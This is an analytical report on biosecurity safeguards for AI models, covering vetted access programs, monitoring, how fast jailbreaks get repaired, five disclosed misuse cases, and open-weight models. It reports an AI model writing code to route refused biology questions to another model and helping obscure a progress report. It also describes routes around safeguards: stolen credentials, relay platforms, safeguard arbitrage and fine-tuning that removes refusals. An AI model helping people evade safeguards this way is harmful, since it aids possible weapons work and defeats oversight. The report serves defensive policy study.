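Checking who is asking can separate people whose questions a filter can't tell apart. Suppose that in one year, 1,000 virologists and two attackers ask a model the same question about failing cultures. A filter that blocks the attackers also blocks every virologist. If the developer instead gives answers only to people it has vetted, and vetting admits 90% of the virologists and 5% of the attackers, about 900 virologists get an answer. The expected number of attackers who get one is 0.1, compared with two if everyone got an answer.

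Those numbers are invented, and real checks may do worse, because an attacker who knows the rules can prepare for them and apply again. The 100 scientists left out would mostly be those with the least paperwork to support their applications.

### The programs in late 2026

Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes the company's Life Sciences Verification Program, which lets approved professionals use Claude Mythos with safeguards designed for research and development. Fable passes the same questions to a weaker Opus model. The difference matters to working scientists, since nearly 50% of the protein binders that Mythos 5.1 designed for 12 targets worked in Anthropic's tests.

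At the September launch, only a set of US organizations could use Mythos 5.1. Anthropic had enrolled the first life scientists in its access program in partnership with the US government, and said it was working with the government to admit more organizations at home and abroad. In November, life scientists still needed to go through the program to use Mythos 5.2, according to TrustList's *Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), a software directory entry. The entry lists the same price for Mythos and Fable, so approval doesn't seem to cost extra. It also says Mythos comes without Fable's biology safeguards, but this overstates the difference, since Anthropic described the safeguards on Mythos 5.1 as "more permissive".

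OpenAI said in June 2025 that it was working on rules for giving vetted institutions its "maximally helpful" models. Organizations that want to use its main models for biology can now apply through a form, *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*. OpenAI also has a separate model for life-sciences research, GPT-Rosalind. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026), the limited preview began in April and access opened to eligible organizations worldwide on September 11. Selected developers and government partners working on biodefense can get GPT-Rosalind through another program, and The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model* reports that OpenAI pays for their access.

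Google does not appear to have announced an equivalent vetted-access program for Gemini. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI seems to have published how many applicants it has admitted or rejected, or how long a decision takes. Without those figures, nobody outside the companies can tell whether vetted access has restored much of what the filters block.

### From application to withdrawal

OpenAI's forms give the fullest public account of what applicants must show. Applicants must prove their identity, their tie to the organization and their authority to apply on its behalf. The research must fit the organization's mission. For Rosalind, OpenAI also checks government ID and asks for research with "clear public benefit", according to *Request access*. The organization must also give access only to people with a defined need, remove it promptly when the need ends, and protect accounts against takeover.

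Anthropic has published less about its criteria for the new program. For earlier exemptions from its classifiers, it vetted users by hand, checking whether their organization was legitimate and complied with company policies, and how well it protected information.

Approval lifts only some restrictions. OpenAI's *Life science research special access program* lets models give more detailed answers in dual-use areas but still blocks anything associated with weaponization or other acute risks. The company's usage policies and monitoring also stay in force. This roughly matches BioTIER, which proposes reserving the middle of its three sets of questions for verified scientists.

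Approved users give up some privacy in return for access. Since June 2026, Anthropic has kept prompts and answers from its most capable models for 30 days under its *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, even for organizations that had arranged for no retention. That is short compared with the weeks or months of help in Anthropic's threat model, so a reviewer could miss a slow project unless something in it was flagged early.

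Many businesses disliked the rule, and Anthropic is replacing it for them. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) describes a system that stores the records in cloud infrastructure the customer controls. By default, the customer's staff do any human review. This protects trade secrets and patients' data, but it is a weaker check on a laboratory whose managers are misusing the model.

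Developers can take access away much faster than they grant it. OpenAI may suspend or end access at its "sole discretion" and without a refund, or demand more documents before letting the work continue. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), which covers all users, lets the company respond to a suspected violation with anything from a warning to termination.

### One laboratory's application

Suppose the vaccine researcher with the failing cultures applies to a program with terms like OpenAI's. The details and decisions below are invented.

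| Step | What the developer finds | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant | She has applied alone, from a personal account | Return the form and ask her institute to apply |
| Institution | The institute confirms her post, and vaccine research is part of its mission | Continue |
| Purpose | She lists the vaccine cultures and a loosely described second project on how the virus changes | Approve the first and ask for the institute's biosafety review of the second |
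| Security | Twelve people share one login | Hold the application until each person has an account |
| Users | Eight of the twelve work on the vaccine | Admit eight |
| Safeguards | The public filter blocks help with her cultures | Lift that block, but keep the blocks on weaponization and the monitoring |
| Third month | The institute reports within 24 hours that someone abroad has used a colleague's account | Suspend the account and read its recent conversations |
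| Twelfth month | The second project has passed its biosafety review | Assess it as a new request |

The developer can complete most of these steps by checking documents. The applicant's purpose is harder to verify, because few AI companies employ enough virologists to judge a research plan in every specialty. The developer in this example relies on the institute's biosafety committee, whose members may know the science better but also work alongside the applicant.

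The researcher gets help with her cultures, though perhaps weeks after she asked. That delay would matter little for a vaccine that takes years to develop, but it could make the program useless in an outbreak. Public-health laboratories would therefore need to apply before an emergency.

### Approving an organization, a person or a project

OpenAI mainly approves organizations. One decision can cover hundreds of scientists, and an organization can sign a contract, employ security staff and answer for what its people do. But everyone in an approved organization benefits from a reputation they may not have earned.

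This design also favors large institutions. OpenAI's terms call for naming someone to watch for insider threats and dividing sensitive duties among staff, which a company of three can hardly do. Most customers must also cover OpenAI's costs if a third party makes a claim over misuse of their access, which a university could accept more easily than a start-up could. Students can take part through their institutions, since the approved uses include supervised scientific education, but a student or independent researcher has no obvious way to apply alone.

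Approving named individuals would suit people who move between laboratories, and it makes sharing a login a clear violation. But it requires the developer to collect more personal information and make many more decisions. Any test of who counts as a scientist will also tend to favor people with established careers. In August 2026, for example, Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* limited a discounted plan to principal investigators (scientists who lead laboratories) at academic and nonprofit institutions. They could add their staff, but a junior researcher could not start a plan. The discount didn't lift any biology restrictions.

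Project-based exemptions are the narrowest. Anthropic's *Rare disease research grants* says that projects likely to trigger its biology classifiers may be eligible for one. The rules of the company's wider science program also require a biosecurity assessment of each application. A project-based exemption could help a small group with a good idea and no security department, and the developer can lift only the blocks that the project needs lifted. But research changes direction, and each change would need another decision. An attacker can also write a convincing proposal, and the chikungunya request that Anthropic blocked was for a grant application.

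A sensible program would combine the three by requiring an organization that is accountable for the work, a list of named users, and separate approval for the riskiest projects. OpenAI's terms already come fairly close, because they allow an approved organization only the uses in its application and give access only to people who need it.

Every design so far has disadvantaged researchers in poorer countries. Anthropic's program began with US organizations only. OpenAI's worldwide opening is an improvement, but Rosalind's criteria still include "enterprise-grade" security, which a provincial public-health laboratory may not have, even though it may be the first to see a new outbreak. Developers could reduce the problem by providing a secure online workspace, so that the laboratory would need little more than verified staff and a browser.

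### How vetted access can fail

An attacker who steals the credentials for an approved account gets its access without being vetted. Anthropic says that some of the misuse it saw in 2026 involved stolen or misappropriated business credentials, and that such thefts are hard to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behavior. It also pays outside firms to look for leaked credentials on forums and black markets. OpenAI requires customers to report suspected unauthorized access within 24 hours, which helps only once the customer has noticed it.

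The Next Web reports that a few of Anthropic's contractors exploited a flaw to get an API key, a code that lets software use a model. The route stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Claude Mythos Preview with no biology classifiers blocking its answers. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, but it learned from an outside tip rather than detecting the problem itself.

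A dishonest insider at an approved institution could misuse its access. The FBI concluded that a scientist at a US Army biodefense laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001, and any vetting program would probably have approved that laboratory. To address this risk, OpenAI requires channels for reporting misconduct, regular reviews of who has access, and background checks where appropriate. These precautions are standard in other industries, but neither company has published evidence that they catch misuse of a biology model.

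When a real scientist at a real institution is doing dangerous work, only the check on purpose can help. In the cases that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026, the company didn't know even afterwards whether the users meant to develop a pathogen, according to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*. A state weapons program could supply a real institute, a real biosafety committee and a plausible medical project. If the project passes the check on purpose, the main protection left is the blocks on weaponization, which are weakest against experts who can break their work into parts that look harmless.

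Exemptions tend to spread because each extension looks minor and refusing it annoys a customer. The clearest example is the gap in Anthropic's contractor safeguards, where a setting meant for internal use switched off both blocking and logging for about 50,000 people. Outside vendors had screened them, but Anthropic said many of those vendors could not have stopped even the less skilled attackers in its threat model. It concluded that such an attacker could probably have been hired.

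Anthropic later used a model to search the conversations, and the model flagged 1,197 as high risk. All but 62 came from the company's own teams or from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. That is reassuring about this group, but it doesn't show that the exemption was safe, because an attacker would have had months to use it before anyone looked.

An access program's size alone adds risk. If each account had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being stolen in a year, a program with 50 users would have about a 5% chance of losing at least one account that year, while a program with 50,000 users would lose about 50.

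The scope of access can also widen while the list of users stays the same. OpenAI says eligible organizations will keep getting the latest Rosalind models as they come out. A laboratory that passed the checks for one model could receive a much more capable one without a new decision. An expiry date on approvals or a new review whenever a model crosses a capability threshold would prevent this.

Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) suggests that developers consider opening access for safe and defensive uses before general use, which would at least limit the number of early users. It also warns that AI agents may learn to rebuild restricted biology software from published papers and open code. If they do, restricting access to the original software will give less protection than it does now.

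### Who should decide

A laboratory that uses both Claude and GPT models has to pass two companies' vetting, with different forms and rules. Someone rejected by one company can apply to the other, which may never learn of the rejection. A shared credential would reduce the paperwork and let every developer respond when one of them withdraws access.

NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) offers a possible basis for common rules. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, wants access to depend on how risky a tool is and what kind of access the user would get. For example, someone who sends questions to a hosted tool could face lighter checks than someone who downloads it. NTI also wants developers to balance security against fair access, and argues that hosted access with proper oversight can bring in more users. The framework covers specialized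 biology tools, but its principles would also fit general models. Even with common rules, a shared credential would need someone to issue it.

A government could vet the researchers. The United States already registers laboratories that hold the most dangerous pathogens and screens the people who handle them, so a developer could accept that registration as strong evidence that an applicant is legitimate. But it wouldn't cover computational biologists who never touch a pathogen. Anthropic's program is the closest that exists to government vetting of AI users, although the company has not explained how much say the government has over individual applicants. Officials can check intelligence that no company has. But they may favor their own country's scientists, and a credential controlled by one government is of little use to researchers whose country is on bad terms with that government.

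Privacy is a serious objection to any shared vetting system. Spies and attackers would want a central register of who works on dangerous pathogens, where, and on what. A scientist rejected by mistake would also be turned away by other developers using the system. The system could limit both problems by telling developers only whether a credential is valid and at what level, and leaving the research plans with whoever did the vetting.

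The objection to private vetting is that a company with products to sell decides who counts as a scientist. OpenAI's special access program is for institutions that already have service agreements, and they request an application from their account representative. Both OpenAI and Anthropic also promote their models for drug discovery, so they could end up judging applicants who compete with their best customers. There is no evidence that either has abused this power. But OpenAI's terms let it suspend access at its own discretion, the rules of Anthropic's science program make its selections "final and binding", and neither document offers an independent appeal.

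Company vetting is still better than no vetting, since the practical alternative in 2026 is a filter that blocks nearly every virologist. The case for letting companies decide would be much stronger if they explained rejections, let an outside panel of scientists hear appeals, and published how many applicants they accept by country and type of institution.

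## Monitoring use and repairing failures after release

Some attackers will get past the filters, and a few may get through vetting. The developer has to notice and repair these failures before anyone can exploit them for the weeks or months a weapons project would take. Most of the public evidence about this work comes from Anthropic. The company knew of no public universal jailbreak in the first nine months of its 2025 safeguards. But it took longer than it had hoped to fix the jailbreaks that testers found privately, and it overlooked the gap in its contractor safeguards for eleven months.

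### What stored conversations can reveal

In its 2025 plan, Anthropic expected offline monitoring to show which jailbreaks people were using and how often they discovered new ones. In this kind of monitoring, slower and stronger classifiers are run on stored conversations. By February 2026, Anthropic had lowered the priority of this work because it hadn't found the results "actionable enough".

Four months later, the company introduced its 30-day retention rule for its most capable models. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that classifiers can detect some attacks only by examining many requests together. The two decisions are compatible, since monitoring that rarely finds a new jailbreak may still reveal a suspicious project. But Anthropic doesn't seem to have published how many cases of biological misuse it found only because it had stored the data, so the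 argument for retention depends more on reasoning than on published results.

Threat intelligence provides other leads. Outside firms search the dark web for jailbreaks and leaked credentials, and an internal team follows up reports from detection tools, partners and public sources. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, investigators first work out what a user was doing and, if the evidence allows, who the user is. They then ban the accounts and use what they learned to improve the safeguards.

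### The cost in privacy

By default, no Anthropic employee can read the conversations kept under the 30-day rule. If an automated system flags one, a small group of approved reviewers can open it, and each access is recorded in a log they can't alter. The company deletes everything else after 30 days unless the law requires it to keep a record.

People with personal accounts can lose more privacy. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* says if its systems flag a chat as violating its usage policy, the company may keep the text for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven. Most biology flags, like most blocks, are probably false alarms, so most people whose questions the company keeps or reads will have done nothing wrong.

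OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews a system for finding patterns across related exchanges without requiring its staff to read them. Automated checks compare the exchanges, which stay encrypted or on the customer's own computers. OpenAI receives only the type and severity of a suspected problem. The customer gets the full alert and can choose whether to share the conversation.

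This protects trade secrets and patients' records much better than ordinary retention does. It also makes a doubtful case harder to judge, because an alert's type and severity don't reveal, for example, that a grant application names a military institute. OpenAI could still suspend the account, but it would have less information for deciding whether to. The customer might also be the one hiding the misuse, as happened in one of the cases Anthropic disclosed in September 2026.

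Anthropic's replacement for the 30-day rule, which also leaves records with the customer, was due to roll out in phases from the fall of 2026. In the meantime, Anthropic's *Covered Models* says eligible organizations can use Fable 5.2 for their internal business with no retention. The real-time classifiers still check this traffic, but nobody can search it later for what they missed.

### How quickly a developer can repair a jailbreak

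When a developer learns of a jailbreak, it can ask a language model to write many variations and then train the classifier on them. Anthropic tried this on about 16,000 prompts from its earlier red-teaming, which it divided into an older and a newer half. It generated variations of the older attacks, trained a classifier on them, and tested it on the newer attacks. Their success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%.

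Making the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes, and evaluating it took another hour or two. The repair also made the classifier block more harmless biology questions. On one graduate-level set, false positives rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic thinks that adding harmless examples of advanced biology would probably undo much of this increase.

Testing on later attacks makes sense, because a repair has to work on attacks that nobody has seen yet. But the earlier and later attacks came from the same red-teaming exercise, so many of the later ones were probably related to the earlier ones. The testers also weren't adapting their attacks to the repaired classifier. The twentyfold improvement is therefore good evidence that a developer can quickly block variations on a known attack, but much weaker evidence that it can block a new kind.

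Anthropic expected most quick repairs to take between one and ten days, even though the training takes less than an hour. It says deployment can add days but doesn't break down the delay. Some of the time probably goes to checking, because a rushed repair could block a whole field of research and a classifier has to behave the same way on every cloud service that offers the model. Before deploying significant changes, Anthropic also runs a dedicated bug bounty.

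Other attacks exploit something the classifier can't learn to detect, even with more training. Stopping them can require a new design, such as the exchange classifier, and Anthropic allows weeks to months for this work.

A developer with several jailbreaks to fix must also decide which to fix first. Anthropic considers how widely known a jailbreak is, how good and how general its answers are, what the repair would require, and how it would affect legitimate users. Its draft severity scale for cybersecurity rates jailbreaks on similar grounds. SecurityBrief UK reports that a publicly shared prompt that disables safeguards across many offensive cyber tasks rates CJS-4, while an example copied from common tutorials rates CJS-0. The rating depends on what attackers could already do without the jailbreak, so it can fall as other tools improve. A biology scale would need a similar baseline, and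 specialists would probably disagree about it more.

### Working through the availability estimate

Anthropic's 2025 forecast was that a highly effective public jailbreak would be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. Whether that holds depends on how often new jailbreaks appear and how long each one lasts. Suppose they appear at random, once every *T* days on average, and each works for *R* days before a repair reaches users. The share of the time that at least one is working is:

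*1 − e^(−R/T)*

If a new jailbreak appears every 30 days and lasts three days, the share is 1 − *e*^(−0.1), or 9.5%. The table gives the share for other combinations.

| Days until repaired | New one every 10 days | Every 30 days | Every 90 days | Every 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5% | 3.3% | 1.1% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 25.9% | 9.5% | 3.3% | 1.7% |
| 10 | 63.2% | 28.3% | 10.5% | 5.4% |
| 30 | 95.0% | 63.2% | 28.3% | 15.4% |

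For a model to have an unrepaired public jailbreak on no more than one day in five, the average gap between new jailbreaks has to be about 4.5 times the repair time. For one day in ten, it has to be about 9.5 times. If each repair takes ten days, the looser limit allows a new public jailbreak about every 45 days on average, and the stricter one about every 95 days. If repairs take 60 days, even the looser limit allows only one about every nine months.

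The percentage also doesn't show how the days are distributed. A one-day jailbreak every four and a half days and a 60-day jailbreak every nine months both come to about 20%. An attacker has to keep finding new jailbreaks in the first case, but gets two months of uninterrupted help in the second, which is close to what an attacker needs under Anthropic's threat model. A developer should therefore limit how long any single jailbreak lasts as well as the total share of days per year.

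Fast repairs are much less useful against private jailbreaks, because the developer can't start repairing a jailbreak until it knows about it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a group finds one a year on average, the developer takes 120 days to learn of each, and repairs take three days. The group then has a working jailbreak about 28.6% of the time. Cutting the repair time to one day lowers that only to 28.2%, while halving the detection time lowers it to about 16%. Anthropic's forecast covers only public jailbreaks, so the company could meet it even if a few people kept a working jailbreak secret for months.

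Anthropic argues that many jailbreaks exploit overlapping weaknesses, so fixing known weaknesses may also block some undiscovered jailbreaks. In the rapid-response experiment, training on older attacks also stopped most of the newer ones, which gives this argument some support. But the experiment can't measure how many secret jailbreaks still work.

### How the forecast turned out

In February 2026, Anthropic reported that it knew of no public universal jailbreak since the safeguards began in May 2025, a much better result than it had forecast. It had also found none in private forums through its threat intelligence work, though it acknowledged that it may not have reached the right forums.

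Nine months is a fairly short test. If public jailbreaks appeared once every three months on average, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none in nine months. The record therefore makes a higher rate unlikely, assuming Anthropic would have noticed any jailbreaks. At a rate of one every three months, the forecast would hold comfortably if repairs took ten days but fail if they took 30.

Anthropic took longer than it wanted to fix the jailbreaks it learned of through its bounty and outside testers, and it was still working on the most recent one. The public report gives no repair times, so a reader can't tell which row of the table applies. Anthropic said it was trying to repair jailbreaks faster and would return to the subject in its next Risk Report.

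The contractor gap also affects how to judge the forecast. In 2025, Anthropic said it would treat an output classifier outage that let harmful questions get answers as something like an available universal jailbreak, only worse, but it expected such outages to be rare. By that standard, the gap gave contractors something close to a universal jailbreak, although the model's own refusals still applied. The February report did not cover the contractor platforms. The Next Web reports that Anthropic has since raised its assessment of the risk in February from very low to low.

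### Five biology cases

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five cases in which working scientists used Claude for research that could support biological weapons. None of the scientists used a Fable or Mythos model. Anthropic doesn't claim that any of them meant harm, and it withholds their names, institutions and countries because identifying them could endanger them.

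The chikungunya case began in May 2026, when a real-time classifier blocked the request for help with a grant application. The application presented the researchers as civilians but planned the work for a military institute. That combination led Anthropic to investigate, even though the classifier had apparently blocked every related exchange. Investigators found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries Anthropic doesn't serve. It hid their location and used a service that kept no records. Its developer had also set it up to send another company's model the questions that Claude would refuse.

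Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the relay networks, and told the affected AI companies and government authorities. The operator returned within days. Within weeks, the developer was using the platform again through personal subscriptions under new identities, and the scientists were still reaching Claude through services that retained no data. Claude wrote much of the code that sent biology questions elsewhere, because the developer presented the work as a way to reduce over-refusal. Claude also helped edit later papers from the chikungunya project, which indicates that the research had continued.

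A second researcher, in a region where Claude isn't available, sent it thousands of messages over several weeks for research on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic discovered this in May 2026 but doesn't explain how. The stronger models' classifiers blocked this kind of work, so the researcher used Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two of the weakest models on offer. Anthropic judged that they gave limited, mostly clerical help. "Clerical" seems too mild, since the same account describes help with planning studies and deciding which experiments to do first. But the case is still evidence that the safeguards kept the researcher from getting better advice.

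In the third case, a reseller's account served more than a dozen unrelated customers and exchanged tens of thousands of messages in a few days. One customer used Opus 5 to write a complete grant application for work on the family of viruses that includes smallpox, which took about an hour. The classifiers allowed it because the application focused on weakening a virus, although the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one. Anthropic traced the reseller's logins to infrastructure shared with accounts the company had already banned.

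The last two researchers worked on venoms and toxins within state-supported programs, mostly with medical aims. One asked Claude to keep the descriptions in official progress reports vague. The classifiers mostly let both projects through because they were designed to keep novices from making known weapons, not to stop experts from studying new compounds. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026 for breaking its regional rules, but it doesn't say what first drew its attention to them.

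Those rules made the decision much easier because Anthropic could ban these users for their location without judging their intent. If a scientist in a supported country had asked for the same help, the company would have had to choose between allowing it and accusing someone on weak evidence.

Even a full record of a conversation may not show what the work is for, because a user can sincerely but wrongly believe that its purpose is peaceful. The Soviet biological weapons program Biopreparat employed thousands of researchers, and Anthropic notes that most of them believed their work was basic or defensive science.

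The five cases were selected, so they don't show how common such work is. Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable dual-use potential.

### How outside experts read the cases

Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the report before its release, was the most alarmed. In The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, he calls the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading models.

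*Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) quotes Gregory Koblentz, a biodefense scholar at George Mason University, who disagrees. In his view, nobody can tell from the cases how the research relates to any state weapons program. The pathogens already cause disease in parts of the world, and military institutes study infections to protect their own troops. A false identity might point to a secret program or just to a scientist who wanted the best available tool. A second expert, who asked Gounder for anonymity, also thought the cases could involve legitimate researchers getting around a regional block.

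Koblentz's reading fits the published evidence better. Weber's description goes further than Anthropic's, which doesn't say that any of these people were developing weapons. Jacob Klein, who heads the company's threat intelligence team, called the situation "incredibly nuanced," according to Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research*, which cites the New York Times. The company says it chose to be overly cautious in every case, which is easier to defend for an account ban than for a public accusation.

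Koblentz would judge such a case by looking at the researcher's publications, the institution's affiliations and funding, and other evidence of a weapons program. Intelligence agencies can find most of this far more easily than an AI company can, which is a good reason to share uncertain cases with them. But a report can put an innocent scientist under suspicion, so the company should state what it doesn't know as clearly as what it does.

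Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, credits Anthropic for catching and publishing the cases but worries that doing so was voluntary. He says in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) that the public needs to know that someone is reviewing the most powerful models for serious national security risks. A company that never looked for such cases would have none to disclose and would therefore appear to have a better record than Anthropic.

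Anthropic concludes that classifiers need support from account checks, data retention and vetted access. The three cases that passed the classifiers support this conclusion, although the company had already adopted all of these measures. The cases offer less evidence that bans are a lasting remedy. A ban interrupts a project and forces the operator to rebuild, but the chikungunya platform recovered within days.

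### When to review the whole arrangement

A developer can repair one jailbreak without reconsidering its whole system, but some failures undermine the reasons for thinking the system was adequate. In 2025, Anthropic listed what it would monitor, including its threat model, public jailbreaks, leaked credentials and differences between products. If it learned of a change that could seriously weaken its safety argument, a senior officer was to investigate and act within 30 days. The officer would also consider these things before the release of a new model or product. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* similarly says the company's risk assessments may draw on monitoring after release and investigations of serious incidents.

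Anthropic's list mostly lacks thresholds, which leaves room to explain away each new problem. A developer could set some in advance:

| Subject | Possible trigger for a full review |
|---|---|
| Public universal jailbreaks | One or more working on over 36 days in a year, or for over ten days in a row |
| Private jailbreaks | Any sign that someone used one before the developer knew about it |
| Missing safeguards | Any route to the model on which a required classifier wasn't running |
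| Quality of jailbroken answers | A jailbroken model that performs nearly as well as an unguarded one |
| Threat model | Good evidence that a single short conversation can give an attacker substantial help |
| Vetted access | Theft or misuse of an account with reduced safeguards |
| Burden on research | A sharp rise in blocked requests in any one field of biology |

At least two of these would have triggered a review by mid-2026. Anthropic learned that its classifiers had not been running for contractors, and its researchers found that jailbreaks only slightly reduced Claude Opus 4.6's performance.

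The contractor gap also shows that a review should start by listing every way anyone can reach the model. Anthropic regularly sends identical test prompts through its own service and two outside cloud platforms to check that each blocks the same content, but this can't reveal a missing classifier on a platform left out of the test.

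## Allowing for openly available models

A developer can repair a closed model because it controls access to every copy. Publishing the parameters permanently gives up that control, since nobody can recall the model afterwards, as the terrorism journal CTC Sentinel (2026) points out. The best open-weight models are now only months behind the best closed ones, so an attacker refused by a closed model can use an open-weight one instead.

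### What stops working after a download

People who download a model can leave out the classifiers. The developer can't monitor conversations that stay on the user's own machine, or ban users who have no account. If it learns of a jailbreak, it can publish a repaired version, but the old copies still work. A cloud company that hosts the model can restore some protection by adding filters and checking its customers, but an attacker can look for a host that does neither.

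Further training can also remove a model's refusals. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at the company trained a copy of the model by rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). The copy's refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, and it kept its ability on general science questions. An attacker may not need to do the training, because other people have already published "uncensored" versions of many open models.

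Some open models also refuse less to begin with. CAISI, which tests AI models for the US government, downloaded GLM-5.2, a leading Chinese model, and ran it on its own servers (*Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2*, 2026). The model answered sensitive biology questions much more often and in more detail than the American models CAISI tested, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct. In BioTIER, the strictest open-weight model refused 47.1% of the risky questions, about half the rate of the strictest closed one.

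### If another model will answer

If a closed model refuses a question that a downloadable model answers equally well, an attacker can still get the answer, but the refusal interrupts a vaccine researcher. Marshall and colleagues call the attacker's switch to another model "safeguard arbitrage", and warn that people can also collect pieces of an answer from several models with different rules. The platform in Anthropic's chikungunya case was built to do something similar. It sent another company's model the questions that Claude would refuse.

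The most that a closed model's safeguards can prevent is therefore:

*uplift from the closed model − uplift from the best open model*

In a hypothetical case where the closed model would raise an attacker's chance of success by one percentage point and the open model by 0.6, even perfect safeguards on the closed model would remove only 0.4 points. A developer that compares its safeguarded model with a world without AI will overstate what the safeguards achieve.

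But the difference is rarely zero, and it covers the newest abilities, which may be the most dangerous. Attackers also don't always switch to the best alternative. For example, the bird flu researcher in Anthropic's misuse report used Claude Haiku 4.5 and another weak model. Haiku 4.5 scores 143 on an index of general ability from the research group Epoch AI, while Kimi K2.5, which anyone could download from January, scores 148. The researcher may have used open models as well, but evidently still found Claude worth getting around a regional block to use.

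The argument also becomes a problem if every developer uses it, because each could cite the others' permissive models as a reason to drop its own safeguards. Their combined protection would then disappear, even though no single decision seemed to matter much.

### How large the gap is

On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind, at the level of Claude Fable 5. Anthropic had judged that Fable 5 could give a malicious user significant uplift in biology. Raschka compared general ability, so the result doesn't establish that Ergo could do the same, but it is a good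 reason to test Ergo's biological capabilities.

Most other estimates of the lag are longer. Epoch AI put the average at four months for early 2026, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts it at about 4.4. CAISI found GLM-5.2 roughly equal to a closed model released six months earlier. It put another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4, eight months behind the US frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. In cybersecurity, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a similar figure for a newer model.

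The choice of test explains some of the spread. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten months on private ones. Public questions may have been in the models' training data, so the private tests are probably the better guide to what an attacker would gain or lose by switching.

None of these figures is for biology, but tests of gpt-oss offer one clue. In 2025, after extra training, gpt-oss roughly equaled OpenAI's closed o3 on four biology tests from SecureBio, less than four months after o3's release. Both models were much weaker than current ones.

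A three-month gap has very different consequences from a ten-month gap. In the earlier hypothetical example, a broad filter prevented 160 expected deaths a year. Suppose a developer releases one model a year, and each model's filter becomes useless once an equally capable open model appears.

| Open model catches up after | Expected deaths the filter prevents that year |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 40 |
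| 6 months | 80 |
| 10 months | 133 |
| More than a year | 160 |

In that example, the filter also caused harm equivalent to 45 deaths a year. If that harm stayed the same, a three-month gap would mean the filter was no longer worth keeping for the whole year. But the harm would also fall somewhat, because blocked scientists could switch to the open model. The vaccine researcher's institute could run one on its own computers, and she could get help with her cultures without applying to anyone. The filter would then set her back by a few months of AI progress, about as much as it would set back an attacker.

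Companies release new models every few months, so the filter nearly always blocks something that open models can't yet provide. The table still gives a good reason not to make restrictions permanent. When an open model catches up on a particular subject, the developer should check again whether blocking that subject achieves anything.

AISI values the gap because it gives defenders time to prepare, using the best closed models before attackers get equivalent open ones. This works better in cybersecurity than in biology, because a software company can sometimes fix a flaw in days, while developing a vaccine or a new system for detecting outbreaks usually takes far longer than three months. In biology, the gap is more useful for learning which abilities are dangerous and warning the people who are about to publish similar models.

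### Removing hazardous biology from the training data

Removing a model's refusals cannot bring out knowledge the model never learned. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) tested this idea by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text. One model was trained on unfiltered text. For the others, a program flagged every document containing at least two words linked to hazardous biology, which came to 8.42% of the main training set. The strongest filter removed every flagged document. A milder version used a classifier to recheck flagged documents from the final stage of training and kept nearly half of them. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

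The filtered models did no better than chance on a test that used WMDP questions but hid the answer choices. Hiding the choices matters because always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original four-choice test. The filtered models showed no loss of general knowledge or common-sense reasoning outside biology.

The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by training the models on the kind of text the filter had removed. The filtered models resisted this attack throughout its 10,000 steps and roughly 300 million tokens. Earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps. One of these, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal processing of hazardous text. It worked about as well as filtering before any further training, but even training on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid it. A hospital that trained such a model on its own records could therefore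 remove the safeguard by accident.

This is the best evidence that an open developer can build in protection that lasts, but the attack took only about 17 hours on two data-center chips, which would cost a few hundred dollars at most to rent. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who could spend at least $1 million. The models were also small, and a much larger one might infer some of the missing facts from the biology it was trained on.

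Filtering doesn't stop a model from using documents that someone gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a scientific abstract containing the answer, the filtered models answered well. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but an attack that combined further training with supplied documents defeated every defense they tested. An attacker would still have to find the right documents, so filtering probably protects better against novices than against experts. Teaching the models false biology did not help, and often raised their scores on the hazardous questions.

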